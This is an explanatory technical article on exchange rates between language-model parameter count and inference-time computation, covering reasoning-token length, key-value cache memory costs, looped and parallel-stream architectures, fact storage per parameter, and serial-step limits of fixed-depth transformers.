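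Models of different sizes may need different numbers of tokens for the same piece of reasoning, such as adding up a list of numbers or working out one step of a plan. Suppose the number of tokens is proportional to N^(−s), where N is the model's number of parameters. By the 2N rule, the compute is then proportional to N^(1−s). A model ten times larger uses ten times the compute if s is 0, and the same compute if s is 1, because it then needs only a tenth as many tokens.

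In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Laber, Shafi and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek had made these models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1. The four tasks were adding numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. Each task had 100 problems at each length n, with n between 2 and 500.

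Larger models could handle much longer problems. In the addition task, the chance of success fell roughly exponentially with the length of the list. The length over which it fell by a factor of e, ignoring a small floor, was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. Doubling the parameters multiplied this length by about 1.6.

The chains of thought, however, barely changed with model size. Laber and colleagues counted only correct answers and fitted their average length as

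tokens = A·(n/n₀)^a,

where n₀ is a typical problem length. They then checked whether A fell as models grew. For the list task, A was proportional to N^(−0.03), so s was 0.03. Across the whole 47-fold range of sizes, that is a saving of only 11%. For addition s was close to zero, for odd and even there was perhaps a slight saving, and for brackets the larger models wrote slightly more at two of the three sampling temperatures (settings for how random the choice of tokens is).

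These results come from only five models, so a moderate token saving by the larger models could have gone unnoticed. For the list task, the 95% interval for s runs from −0.25, where the largest model would use 2.6 times as many tokens as the smallest, to 0.32, where it would use 71% fewer.

Shim and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They compared the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of the GSM8K word problems, and report that the larger model was more accurate and used fewer tokens. The size of the difference in token use is hard to judge, because their discussion gives no figures for it and the caption of their chart refers to models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They also report a similar trend in the R1-distilled models, which are the models Laber and colleagues tested, so a difference between model families cannot fully explain the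 conflicting results.

Part of the disagreement may come from which answers the researchers counted. Suppose a small and a large model both write 2,000 tokens when they are right and 20,000 when they are wrong. If the small model is right half of the time and the large one 90% of the time, their averages are 11,000 and 3,800. The large model appears to need about a third as many tokens, although both use the same number on any problem they both solve. Shim and colleagues averaged over all responses. Small models do produce some extremely long correct responses. A 1.5-billion-parameter model used 32,206 tokens to correctly answer a word problem about Halley's Comet, and most of them repeated the same conclusion. Excluding wrong answers would therefore not exclude every very long response.

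Counting only correct answers can also distort the comparison. If a small model's longer chains are more likely to contain a mistake, its correct answers will come from unusually short chains, which would hide a real advantage of the large model.

The tasks also differ in how much reasoning a larger model can skip. Adding 200 numbers takes at least some work for each number, whatever the model's size. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) proves that on several simple tasks, the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the length of the problem, and GPT-5.2's token use grew this way. A word problem, by contrast, usually has a short solution, and much of a long chain of reasoning goes into misreadings and repeated checks that a more capable model can leave out.

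A minimum number of steps doesn't explain the list task, though. Finding the item at position 37 takes hardly any reasoning, yet the larger models' correct answers were no shorter on that task. A likelier reason is that all five models learned from chains written by DeepSeek-R1, and may have picked up the length of those chains along with the methods in them. Laber and colleagues add that current training rewards correctness but not brevity.

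Evidence from other models is mixed:

- Du and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and solved 21.5%. The largest model in the family, with 397 billion parameters, averaged 26,200 tokens and solved 67.5%.
- In two families of models that also process images, *When to Think and When to Look* (2025) reports shorter answers at each step from 4 to 8 to 32 billion parameters.
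- Qwen3-32B wrote slightly more than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart in the experiments of *Thinking Without Words* (2026).
- *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) gives single examples of older models in which the larger one wrote far more, and attributes the difference to training.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect some saving. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) argues that a larger model represents more of a task at once, so it works best with fewer steps. However, ordinary training does not guarantee that a model will use the best number of steps.

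In the Qwen3.5 comparison, s could look as large as 0.67. The larger model uses only 17 billion of its parameters on each token, so Du and colleagues measure its size by the geometric mean of total and active parameters. By that measure it has 82 billion parameters, nine times as many as the small model, and it uses 4.4 times fewer tokens. But the averages include the small model's many failures, so most of the difference in tokens may have nothing to do with reasoning that both models can complete. For such reasoning, an s near zero seems a better starting point. The compute needed for a fixed chain of thought would then be roughly proportional to model size.

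The same figures also include a pair of models in which more inference compute did not make up for fewer parameters. If only active parameters are counted, the 9-billion-parameter model used about 2.3 times as many FLOPs per problem as the large one but solved less than a third as many problems.

### Memory and waiting time

The 2N rule leaves out attention, which makes the later tokens in a chain cost more than the early ones. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, put the full count per token for a large transformer at

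2N + 2 × layers × attention width × context length.

Because the context gets longer as the model writes, total attention arithmetic grows with the square of the chain's length. Doubling the chain doubles the parameter arithmetic but quadruples the attention arithmetic.

Reading memory can take longer than the arithmetic. To avoid processing the whole text again for every new token, a model stores intermediate results for each earlier token in a key-value cache, which it must read each time it generates a token. A server can process thousands of requests together and read the parameters once for all of them, but each request has its own cache.

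Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, put arithmetic and memory traffic into one cost. For a short question and an answer of L tokens, it is approximately

2NL + (r + I)·D·L²,

where D is the size of the cache per token and r adjusts for how the network shares cached values between parts of its attention. I is the amount of arithmetic the chip can do in the time it takes to read one unit of memory, and it is large on modern chips. In their estimates, the L² term is 10 to 1,000 times the first term once an answer exceeds about 4,000 tokens.

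Longer reasoning puts small models at a disadvantage because their caches are not proportionally smaller. For 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B needs a 3.5-gigabyte cache, nearly three times the size of the model. Qwen3-32B has over 50 times as many parameters, but its cache takes only 8 gigabytes. Within this family, doubling the parameters increases the cache by a factor of only 1.18.

Sadhukhan and colleagues give an example with models of 4 and 14 billion parameters. If cost depends only on parameters, the small model can write about 24,000 tokens for what the large one spends on 8,000. When the L² term dominates, it can write only about 9,000. More generally, two models then cost the same when

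L_small / L_large = √(D_large / D_small).

Under the 1.18 rule, a model a tenth of the size gets only about 1.3 times as many tokens for the same cost, compared with ten times as many under the 2N rule. For the smaller model to be the better choice, the exponent between parameters and tokens must therefore reach about 8 rather than 1, which is far above any exponent measured for reasoning.

Repeated sampling is less affected, because each sample has its own cache and compute grows only in proportion to the number of samples. Even so, the model a tenth of the size gets only about 1.7 times as many samples of equal length, rather than ten times as many. The advantage of small models in repeated sampling at equal FLOPs could therefore shrink or disappear if the samples are long chains of thought. It is more likely to hold for short answers, where parameters still account for most of the compute.

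Experiments match this arithmetic. Sadhukhan and colleagues ran Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the AIME 2024 problems and varied the maximum chain length. When they counted only FLOPs, every size was the best choice for some range of budgets. With memory included, the 14-billion-parameter model beat those with 4 and 8 billion even at accuracies below 40%, and the smallest model was competitive only where accuracy was negligible. Chains longer than 10,000 tokens were a good use of the budget only for the two largest models. Choosing models by both FLOPs and memory reduced the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three.

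They conclude that a developer should increase model size to about 14 billion parameters before using more compute on reasoning. This threshold was 7 billion in the R1-distilled family, and it also depends on the chip and the design of the attention. With sparse attention, in which each new token reads only selected parts of the cache, the L² term becomes roughly proportional to L and small models become competitive again. A small model may also be better on a personal computer, which serves one user at a time and has to read all the parameters for every token.

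A long chain also takes time, because a model generates tokens in order and adding more chips does not change that. If a small model needs 14.4 times as many tokens as a larger one, it must generate them 14.4 times as fast to finish in the same time. Sun and colleagues priced this delay at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. On software repairs that sol solved at every effort level, extra high effort cost $1.24 per task in model charges and $4.62 with waiting included. The higher figure assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting, so it is closer to an upper limit for people who let agents run in the background.

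*Rethinking Model Efficiency* (2026) found the same disadvantage in models that answer questions about images. Larger models that answered briefly were faster and more accurate than small ones that reasoned at length. The small models also often failed to give the answer in the required format after a long chain of reasoning and needed an extra round of generation to produce it.

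## Repeated layers and parallel streams inside the network

A model can also use more computation per token without writing more tokens. A looped model runs some of its layers several times, while a model with parallel streams processes several slightly different copies of the same text at once. In both cases, almost all of the extra computation reuses existing parameters.

These methods give the cleanest exchange rates because they involve no verifier, no selection among sampled answers and no chain of thought whose length varies between models. Researchers train ordinary and modified models on the same text and compare their validation loss, the loss on text held back from training. They then use a scaling law to find the modified model's effective parameter count, which is the size an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss after training on the same number of tokens.

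### How a looped model works

Most looped models have three parts. The prelude, a few layers at the start, runs once and turns each token into an internal state, a long list of numbers. A block of middle layers then updates that state r times, using the same parameters each time. The coda, a few layers at the end, runs once and predicts the next token.

Huginn, for example, has two prelude layers, a four-layer block and two coda layers. When the block runs 16 times, the model applies 68 layers in total but stores parameters for only eight. Other designs have no prelude or coda. Ouro runs its whole 48-layer stack four times, as *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes.

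Looped models often match much larger ordinary ones, but *SMELT* (2026) points out that most comparisons hold only the parameter count equal. The looped model then uses several times as much computation, so its lead reflects both the extra computation and any benefit of the design.

### What one repetition is worth

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, avoided this problem by making every model run 20 layers per token. The ordinary models had 20 distinct layers. The looped models had two prelude layers, two coda layers and a block of eight, four or two layers that ran two, four or eight times respectively. Models of the same width therefore used almost the same compute per token, but the looped ones had 61%, 41% or 31% of the ordinary model's parameters.

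The researchers trained 116 models on six compute budgets, the largest nearly 50 times the smallest, and fitted

L = E + A/(N_once + r^φ·N_rec)^α + B/D^β.

This is the Chinchilla formula with the parameter count replaced by an effective count. N_once is the number of parameters in the prelude and coda, and N_rec is the number in the repeated block. The exponent φ determines how much the repetitions add. If φ were 0, r^φ would always be 1, and running the block again would use compute without reducing the loss. If φ were 1, a block run four times would be as good as four different blocks of the same size.

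The fitted value was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. It was similar for the smaller budgets (0.44) and the larger ones (0.49). Adding models that ran 18 or 24 layers per token gave 0.47.

For example, an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters in 20 layers has 50 million parameters per layer. The version that repeats its block four times has 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 distinct layers, or about 400 million parameters. A small extra layer, which feeds the prelude's output back in before each repetition, brings the total to 410 million. The model still runs 2 + 4 × 4 + 2 = 20 layers per token, so training it takes about as much compute as training the 1-billion-parameter model on the same text. In the effective size, each prelude and coda layer counts once, and each of the four layers in the block counts 4^0.46 = 1.89 times. The total is 4 + 4 × 1.89 = 11.6 layers, or about 580 million parameters.

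A developer who chooses the looped model over an ordinary 580-million-parameter one stores about 30% fewer parameters but uses 1.7 times as many FLOPs per token, in both training and use. At each training compute budget, the looped models had a higher loss than the best ordinary model, by 0.03 to 0.06 with two repetitions, 0.05 to 0.08 with four and 0.09 to 0.12 with eight.

Schwethelm and colleagues summarise each recurrence as worth roughly half a unique block, which is an average for about four repetitions. By their formula, the second run of a block adds 38% of the block's parameters to the effective count, the fourth adds 23% and the eighth adds 16%.

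The exchange exponent is simplest for a model that repeats all of its layers. Its effective size is r^φ·N and its compute per token is proportional to r, so the exponent is φ. The model needs 2^(1/0.46), or about 4.5, repetitions to match a model twice its size, and these take 2.3 times as many FLOPs as the larger model. A prelude and coda lower the exponent somewhat. In the example, running 20 layers instead of eight takes 2.5 times the compute and raises the effective size by a factor of 1.45, which gives an exponent of 0.40.

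### How training and design change φ

The value 0.46 applies to one way of building and training looped models. Schwethelm and colleagues tested two changes and refit the law for each on their four smaller budgets. The original design gave 0.45 on those budgets.

The first change was truncated backpropagation, a common way to save training compute. The model still runs every repetition, but training works backwards through only the last half of them to compute the parameter updates. This saved about 30% of the training compute per token, which the researchers used to train on about 1.3 times as many tokens. The extra tokens lowered the loss, but each repetition became less useful and φ fell to 0.38, probably because the early repetitions no longer received an accurate training signal.

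Schwethelm and colleagues also tried hyperconnections, which carry two versions of the internal state from one repetition to the next and mix them with learned weights. This lowered the loss and raised φ to 0.65. At some budgets, the model with two repetitions matched or beat the ordinary one. But the ordinary models didn't have hyperconnections, which can improve them too, so part of the increase in φ may not come from looping. The researchers expect that part to be modest.

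The table repeats the calculation for the model with eight distinct layers and four repetitions.

| φ | Where the value comes from | Effective size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Repetitions add nothing | 400 million |
| 0.38 | Truncated backpropagation | 540 million |
| 0.46 | Main experiment | 580 million |
| 0.65 | Hyperconnections | 690 million |
| 1 | Repetitions are as good as new layers | 1 billion |

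All of these models were small by current standards. As a check, Schwethelm and colleagues trained one ordinary and one looped model with about 20 times their largest earlier budget, on 47 billion tokens each. The ordinary model had 1.14 billion parameters and the looped one, with four repetitions, had 464 million. The looped model's loss was 0.061 higher, meaning it gave the correct next token a probability about 6% lower on average. The gap was 0.05 to 0.08 at the smaller budgets, so there is no sign that it disappears with scale. But this is only one pair of models, which can't provide a new estimate of φ.

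### Does the benefit of repetition have a ceiling?

A power law promises that a small model can reach any effective size with enough repetitions. Schwethelm and colleagues don't claim this, and describe their formula as an approximation for the range before the gains level off. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, fitted a law with a ceiling:

N_eff = N + κ₁·N_loop·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/κ₂)).

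R is the number of repetitions and N_loop is the number of parameters in the repeated block. When fitted to models with up to eight repetitions, this law, which has a ceiling, predicted the loss at 16 repetitions with a typical error of 0.009. A power law fitted to the same models had a typical error of 0.031.

In the final fit, κ₁ is 0.37 for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Repeating such a model's block therefore raises the effective parameter count by at most 37% of the block's parameters, no matter how many times the block runs. Under φ = 0.46, running the block twice would already add 38%.

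The choice of formula can't explain all of this gap, because the two laws differ even at two repetitions, where the law with a ceiling adds only 19%. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi also kept the block the same size, so a 20-layer model with eight repetitions ran 132 layers per token, while Schwethelm and colleagues shrank the block to keep the total at 20 layers. If very deep networks gain little from even more depth, the first design would make repetition look less valuable. The two groups also used different data and training methods.

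Repetition helps more in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, or experts. The model can send a token to different experts on each pass through the block, so later passes can use parameters that earlier ones didn't. With eight experts, the fitted ceiling rises from 37% to about two thirds of the block's active parameters.

### Parallel streams

Repetitions have to run one after another. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that running a whole stack of layers R times multiplies the waiting time by R, and usually the key-value cache as well. Chen, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models*, describe a method called ParScale that runs the extra computation side by side:

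1. The model makes P copies of the input.
2. Each copy gets its own learned prefix, a set of numbers that every attention layer reads as if they came from 48 earlier tokens. The prefixes make the copies, or streams, develop differently.
3. All the streams go through the same network in parallel, without exchanging information.
4. A small additional network looks at the P outputs and assigns each a weight, and the model predicts the next token from the weighted average.

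Each additional stream increases the parameter count by about 0.2%, which covers the prefixes and the additional network. Training treats the average as a single prediction and adjusts everything together. Early in training, the model may put nearly all the weight on a few streams, and the others then stop learning. The researchers prevent this by giving each stream a small minimum weight.

Averaging helps because the streams make partly different errors. The researchers show that, for a simple average, it multiplies the reducible part of the loss by

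(1 + (P − 1)ρ)/P,

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of two streams. If the errors were independent, eight streams would cut the reducible loss to an eighth. If they were identical, the extra streams would add nothing.

To measure the benefit, Chen, Hui and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 4.4 billion parameters, with one, two, four and eight streams. They did this once on Python code and once on the Pile, a broad collection of text, using 42 billion tokens each time. Each doubling of the number of streams lowered the loss by a similar amount, which suggested the law

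N_eff = N·(1 + k ln P).

The constant k was 0.39 for Python and 0.33 for the Pile. Running eight streams therefore acts like multiplying the parameter count by 1.82 on code and 1.70 on general text.

The exchange exponent follows by differentiating ln N_eff with respect to ln P, since compute per token is roughly proportional to P:

k/(1 + k ln P).

Each further 1% of computation replaces fewer parameters than the last. On Python code, the exponent falls from 0.39 for the first extra computation to 0.31 at two streams, 0.25 at four and 0.22 at eight. On general text, it falls from 0.33 to 0.20.

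Under the logarithmic formula, the gain from adding streams grows slowly without limit, but the data don't rule out a limit. When Chen, Hui and colleagues fitted the correlation formula with a constant ρ, they got about 0.89 for Python and 0.90 for the Pile. Adding streams could then never reduce the reducible loss by more than about 10%, equivalent to making the model at most 1.9 times larger for code and 1.7 times larger for general text. This version fitted slightly worse than the logarithm, but the two give similar predictions up to eight streams, the most used in the study. The researchers leave open what happens far beyond eight.

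In a small experiment in *BatchParScale*, Raaschou-jensen, Kaya and Elliott (2026) found that ParScale did worse with eight streams than with four. On a set of simple children's stories, its loss was 1.02 with four streams and 1.27 with eight, under the same minimum-weight rule. They suspect that the streams had become too alike or that the model was not using some of them. A single small experiment doesn't refute the law, but it shows that a model doesn't automatically make good use of additional streams.

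### A power and a logarithm

The table gives the factor by which each law multiplies the model's effective size. For simplicity, the looped columns assume that the model repeats all its layers, a setup neither group tested.

| Computation per token | Looped, φ = 0.46 | Looped, law with a ceiling | Streams, Python code | Streams, general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.38× | 1.19× | 1.27× | 1.23× |
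| 4× | 1.89× | 1.32× | 1.55× | 1.46× |
| 8× | 2.60× | 1.37× | 1.82× | 1.70× |

Effective size grows at similar rates at first under the power law for repetitions and the logarithm for streams, with initial exponents of 0.46 and 0.33 to 0.39, but the logarithm then slows much more. Doubling the effective size takes about 4.5 repetitions, compared with 13 streams on code or 20 on general text. Quadrupling it would take about 20 repetitions or 2,000 streams on code, both far outside the tested range.

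The exponent is well below 1 in all of the studies, so at equal FLOPs a larger ordinary model has a lower loss than a smaller one with repetitions or streams. The results don't establish that looping is better than streams, because the two looped columns differ from each other more than either differs from the columns for streams, and the studies used different data and baselines.

Eight streams take about 4.4 times as many FLOPs as an ordinary model with the same loss on code, but the chip reads the parameters from memory only once for all eight, which saves time when it serves a single user. For a 1.6-billion-parameter model, Chen, Hui and colleagues estimate that enlarging the model to get the same improvement as eight streams would add 22 times as much memory use and six times as much waiting time. The advantage in waiting time shrinks as the chip serves more users at once.

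The estimates cover inputs and outputs of at most 512 tokens each. Each stream has its own key-value cache, so running eight streams would increase Qwen3-0.6B's cache for 32,000 tokens from 3.5 to 28 gigabytes. Parallel streams seem best suited to short answers on a phone or personal computer.

### From loss to task scores

Validation loss averages over every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether a model can solve a problem. A model's effective size on a particular task can therefore be very different from the size implied by its loss.

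Parallel streams helped more on code than on general tasks. The 1.6-billion-parameter model with eight streams scored 39.1% on programming problems, about the same as the ordinary 4.4-billion-parameter model (39.2%). On general tasks it scored 55.7%, close to the ordinary 2.8-billion-parameter model (55.2%). For the four smallest sizes, interpolating between the ordinary models' scores shows that eight streams were worth a 2.3- to 2.7-fold increase in size on code and a 1.3- to 2.0-fold increase on general tasks, compared with the 1.82-fold and 1.70-fold increases estimated from the loss.

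Chen, Hui and colleagues suggest that computation mainly helps reasoning, while parameters mainly help memory. The coding models in their comparison were trained on Python and the others on the Pile, so the training data could also explain the difference. A later experiment avoids this problem by testing the same 1.8-billion-parameter models on every task. Going from one stream to eight added 7.3 points in mathematics, 4.3 in code and 2.6 on general tasks, which supports the suggestion. But the score on MMLU, a broad exam that relies heavily on factual knowledge, also rose 6.6 points, so the division isn't sharp.

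The evidence for looped models is less clear. Schwethelm and colleagues refitted their law to the loss on correct answers to test questions instead of ordinary text, and got a φ of 0.71 for reading comprehension and 0.58 for factual questions, where looped models fell furthest behind. Results on mathematics and simple reasoning were too noisy to fit, so the experiment doesn't show whether φ is higher than 0.46 for reasoning.

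In a larger comparison, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi used the same amount of training compute to train a looped mixture-of-experts model with 0.3 billion active parameters and an ordinary one with 0.6 billion. With four repetitions, the looped model matched the ordinary one on two reasoning benchmarks, averaging 36.5% against 36.4%, but used about 1.5 times as much inference compute. It fell behind across all 14 benchmarks, averaging 46.7% against 50.2%, and a fifth repetition added only 0.2 points. Part of the overall gap may be because the looped model was trained on only half as many tokens.

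A model's loss can fall while a specific ability stays the same. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues modified ParScale so that the streams could exchange information, which lowered the loss a little further. But when they put a fact in one stream and a question about it in another, the models often answered little better than chance.

### Training for the extra computation

In all of these experiments, the models learned during training to use the extra computation. The fitted laws therefore can't be used to predict what would happen if someone ran an ordinary model's layers more times without further training.

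Adding streams to a finished model takes relatively little training. Chen, Hui and colleagues trained a model in the ordinary way on 1 trillion tokens and introduced the streams only for the last 20 billion. With eight streams, this adds about 14% to total training compute, whereas using them throughout would multiply it by about eight. They also improved the coding scores of an existing 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by training only the prefixes and the small network that sets the weights. The original parameters stayed fixed, so a user could switch between numbers of streams.

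Converting an existing model to repeat its layers takes more training. Sukthanker and Cameron found that every successful conversion so far had used tens of billions of tokens. One project needed about 50 billion for models with 1 billion parameters.

Even a model trained to loop gains little from more repetitions than it used in training. *Parcae* (2026) describes models trained with an average of 2 to 12 repetitions and tested with up to 24. As repetitions increased, the loss approached a floor exponentially, levelling off at about the average number used in training. Ouro, which was trained with four repetitions, also showed no gains beyond four.

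## Tasks on which one cannot replace the other

The looped models that Schwethelm and colleagues trained fell furthest behind on factual questions, because no amount of extra computation can make up for missing parameters if a small model never stored the fact. In that case, the exchange exponent is zero. On a problem that takes many steps in a fixed order, a model that answers at once may fail however many parameters it has, so the exponent is infinite.

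### How many facts a parameter can hold

Each layer of a transformer contains an attention part and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites research that describes these networks as working like lookup tables. Some parameters respond to a pattern such as "the capital of France", and others then add information that points to "Paris". Training sets these parameters, and computation at inference time does not add entries to the table.

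The size of a fact can be measured in bits. If an organisation was founded between 1500 and 2025, there are about 500 possible years, and picking out one takes about 9 bits. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that models trained on invented facts store at most 2 bits per parameter, so a founding year takes up about five parameters. By the same estimate, a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits, which the paper puts at more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured 3.6 bits per parameter with random data. The two figures are close, which supports the view that capacity is proportional to size.

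Li tested this on real models with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of size. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the total count predicted accuracy better than the active count. For factual questions, gpt-oss-120b should therefore count as 5.6 times the size of gpt-oss-20b, which is the ratio of their total parameters, rather than 1.4 times, the ratio of their active parameters.

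Part of the fit arises because Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which favours questions on which size helps. The trend over time is more informative. On ordinary benchmarks, the size needed for a given score has been halving about every 3.5 months. At that rate, the accuracy of models of a fixed size on Li's questions would have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month. It rose by 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

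Repeated sampling can hide this limit. If a model's parameters don't store a founding year, 500 random guesses among 500 years will still include the right one 63% of the time. When they do, pass@k counts the question as solved.

### Longer reasoning and recall

A model may also fail to produce a fact it has stored. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models on two sets of simple factual questions, with reasoning switched on and off but the parameters unchanged. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, for k up to 100 samples, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

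To find out why, they replaced the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler raised single-attempt accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on an easier set. Each extra token gives the model another forward pass before it answers, and the model evidently makes some use of these passes. But on SimpleQA-Verified the benefit peaked at about 2,048 tokens of filler and then declined steadily up to 16,384.

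Real reasoning helped more than any amount of filler, because the model recalled related facts that led it to the answer. With reasoning switched off, the model still got most of the improvement when it was given those facts. But if the model made up a fact while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

Longer reasoning therefore substitutes for size on factual questions over a short range, and the weaker models gained the most in relative terms. Training may extend that range a little. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to reason about mathematics don't reason about their own memory as well as they could. Telling gpt-oss-20b to think step by step improved its recall by 1.1% and 1.3% on two sets of questions, and reinforcement learning can teach models to do better. But all of these methods rely on facts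 already stored in the parameters.

### Looped models on knowledge and reasoning

Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested whether repeating a model's layers increases how much it can store (*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, 2025). They trained models with 1 million to 40 million parameters on biographies of up to 500,000 invented people, showing each biography 1,000 times. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or four times.

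The same group then had models evaluate arithmetic expressions without writing down any steps. On the longest expressions, with up to 24 operations, a model with two layers got 7.5% right. Running those two layers six times raised this to 78.0%, while an ordinary model with 12 different layers, which uses the same compute, got 34.8%.

In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in language models trained on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. Their baseline had 24 layers and 1 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Closed-book questions test stored facts, and open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer. The puzzles include short chains of variable assignments, such as "a = 1, b = a, b = ?".

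| Layers | Closed-book | Open-book | Mathematics | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24, run once | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12, run once | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12, run twice | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12, middle four run four times | 11.0 | 32.3 | 28.3 | 56.5 |
| 4, run once | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4, run six times | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

Running 12 layers twice closed only 37% of the gap between a 12-layer model and the 24-layer baseline on closed-book questions, but it beat the baseline on mathematics and puzzles. Extra computation can't explain that win, because both models run 24 layers per token. Having to reuse the same layers seems to push training towards general procedures. Saunshi and colleagues found support for this when they trained a full 24-layer model with a penalty for differences between its layers. The penalty raised its mathematics score from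 29.3% to 36.4% without making it worse at predicting text. Some of the advantage of looped models on reasoning therefore doesn't come from exchanging computation for size.

The evidence that looped models beat ordinary ones on reasoning is also weaker than the evidence that they do worse on knowledge. In the larger pair of models that Schwethelm and colleagues trained, the looped model's loss was 0.081 higher on factual questions and 0.005 lower on reasoning puzzles. But that was a single pair, and their other reasoning results were too noisy to show whether looped models reason better.

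Two results are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the storage limit. The model in the table that repeats only its middle layers nearly matched the baseline on closed-book questions with half the layers, and the φ of 0.58 for factual questions means that repeating layers does add something. A likely explanation is that these models had not reached their storage limit. Zhu and colleagues showed their models every fact 1,000 times, whereas a model trained on ordinary text sees most facts only a few times. Its score then depends partly on how well it learns and retrieves those facts, and repeating layers may help with that.

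Retrieving a single fact doesn't necessarily take many repetitions. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained models that run their layers eight times, and checked after each run how much of a stored fact could be read from the model's internal state. When the models stored facts about 20,000 invented people, the facts were almost fully readable about halfway through the runs. With 100,000 people, this happened 84% of the way through. But when the researchers trained models to give the answer after every run, the first run was enough in all eight set-ups.

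### Looking facts up

Many models can now search the web or a database for facts they lack. Li cites an experiment by Mallen and colleagues (2023) in which retrieval succeeded on obscure facts that models could not recall. The table above provides similar evidence. When given the passage, the model with four repeated layers answered 26.2% of open-book questions, while the baseline with six times as many layers answered 11.2% of closed-book ones. This is only a rough comparison, because the two groups consist mostly of different questions.

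Retrieval lets a model use inference compute in place of stored facts, so factual questions have a finite exchange rate. By the 2N rule, an 8-billion-parameter model uses 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOPs to read a 1,000-token passage. Storing a founding year in five extra parameters adds only about 10 FLOPs to each token the model processes. By this count, storing the fact uses less compute if the model needs it more than once in every 1.6 trillion tokens. But a model can store only facts that appear often enough in its training data, which rules out facts newer than the data.

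A model with a search tool still needs enough knowledge in its parameters to search for the right thing and to detect when a source is wrong. It also needs stored knowledge for some questions that depend on a connection nobody would think to look up. But it no longer needs to store every founding year, and developers have been fitting skills like searching and reading into ever smaller models. An exchange rate measured without tools could therefore greatly underestimate what a small model can do with them.

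### Problems that need steps in order

Within a forward pass, each layer processes all the tokens at the same time, and the layers run one after another. The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential steps the model can take. Making the layers wider adds parameters without adding steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved a formal version of this observation in 2023 by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates may grow, but only as a power of the input length. A transformer of fixed depth that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, even if its width grows with the input.

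Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of fixed depth that writes out T intermediate steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, whatever the circuit's depth. Roughly speaking, the model can compute one gate at a time and write down the result for later passes to read. In the paper's main setting, the steps add nothing if their number grows only as the logarithm of the input length.

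Following a series of shuffles is a good example. Five cards lie in a row, and the question is how they end up.

| Move | Cards after the move |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap the first and second cards | B A C D E |
| Move the first card to third place | A C B D E |
| Swap the third and fifth cards | A C E D B |
| Move the last card to the front | B A C E D |

A model that writes down each row needs only the previous row and the next move to produce the next one, so even a small model can follow 1,000 moves in 1,000 steps. A model that answers at once has to combine all the moves inside its layers. It could merge neighbouring moves in pairs, reducing 1,000 moves to 500, then 250, and so on for ten rounds. Each doubling of the list adds a round, so any fixed number of layers is eventually too small.

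Some long lists don't cause this difficulty. A network can work out whether a light is on after 1,000 flips of a switch by counting the flips, which it can do in parallel because their order doesn't matter. With five cards the order does matter, and nobody has found a comparable shortcut.

The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length and is much less restrictive in practice. If each round of merging took two layers, a 32-layer model could in principle handle 65,536 shuffles at once, though training might not find this method. Li and colleagues trained transformers on shuffles and two other serial tasks, repeated squaring and evaluating logic circuits. A few layers were enough when the models wrote out their steps; otherwise, they needed very many layers or failed.

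Repeating layers also adds sequential steps. Saunshi and colleagues trained small models to add 32 three-digit numbers without writing any intermediate steps. A single layer got none of the sums right, but a single layer run 12 times got 99.6% right, almost as many as 12 different layers. With the number of steps held the same, the extra parameters added almost nothing to accuracy on this task.

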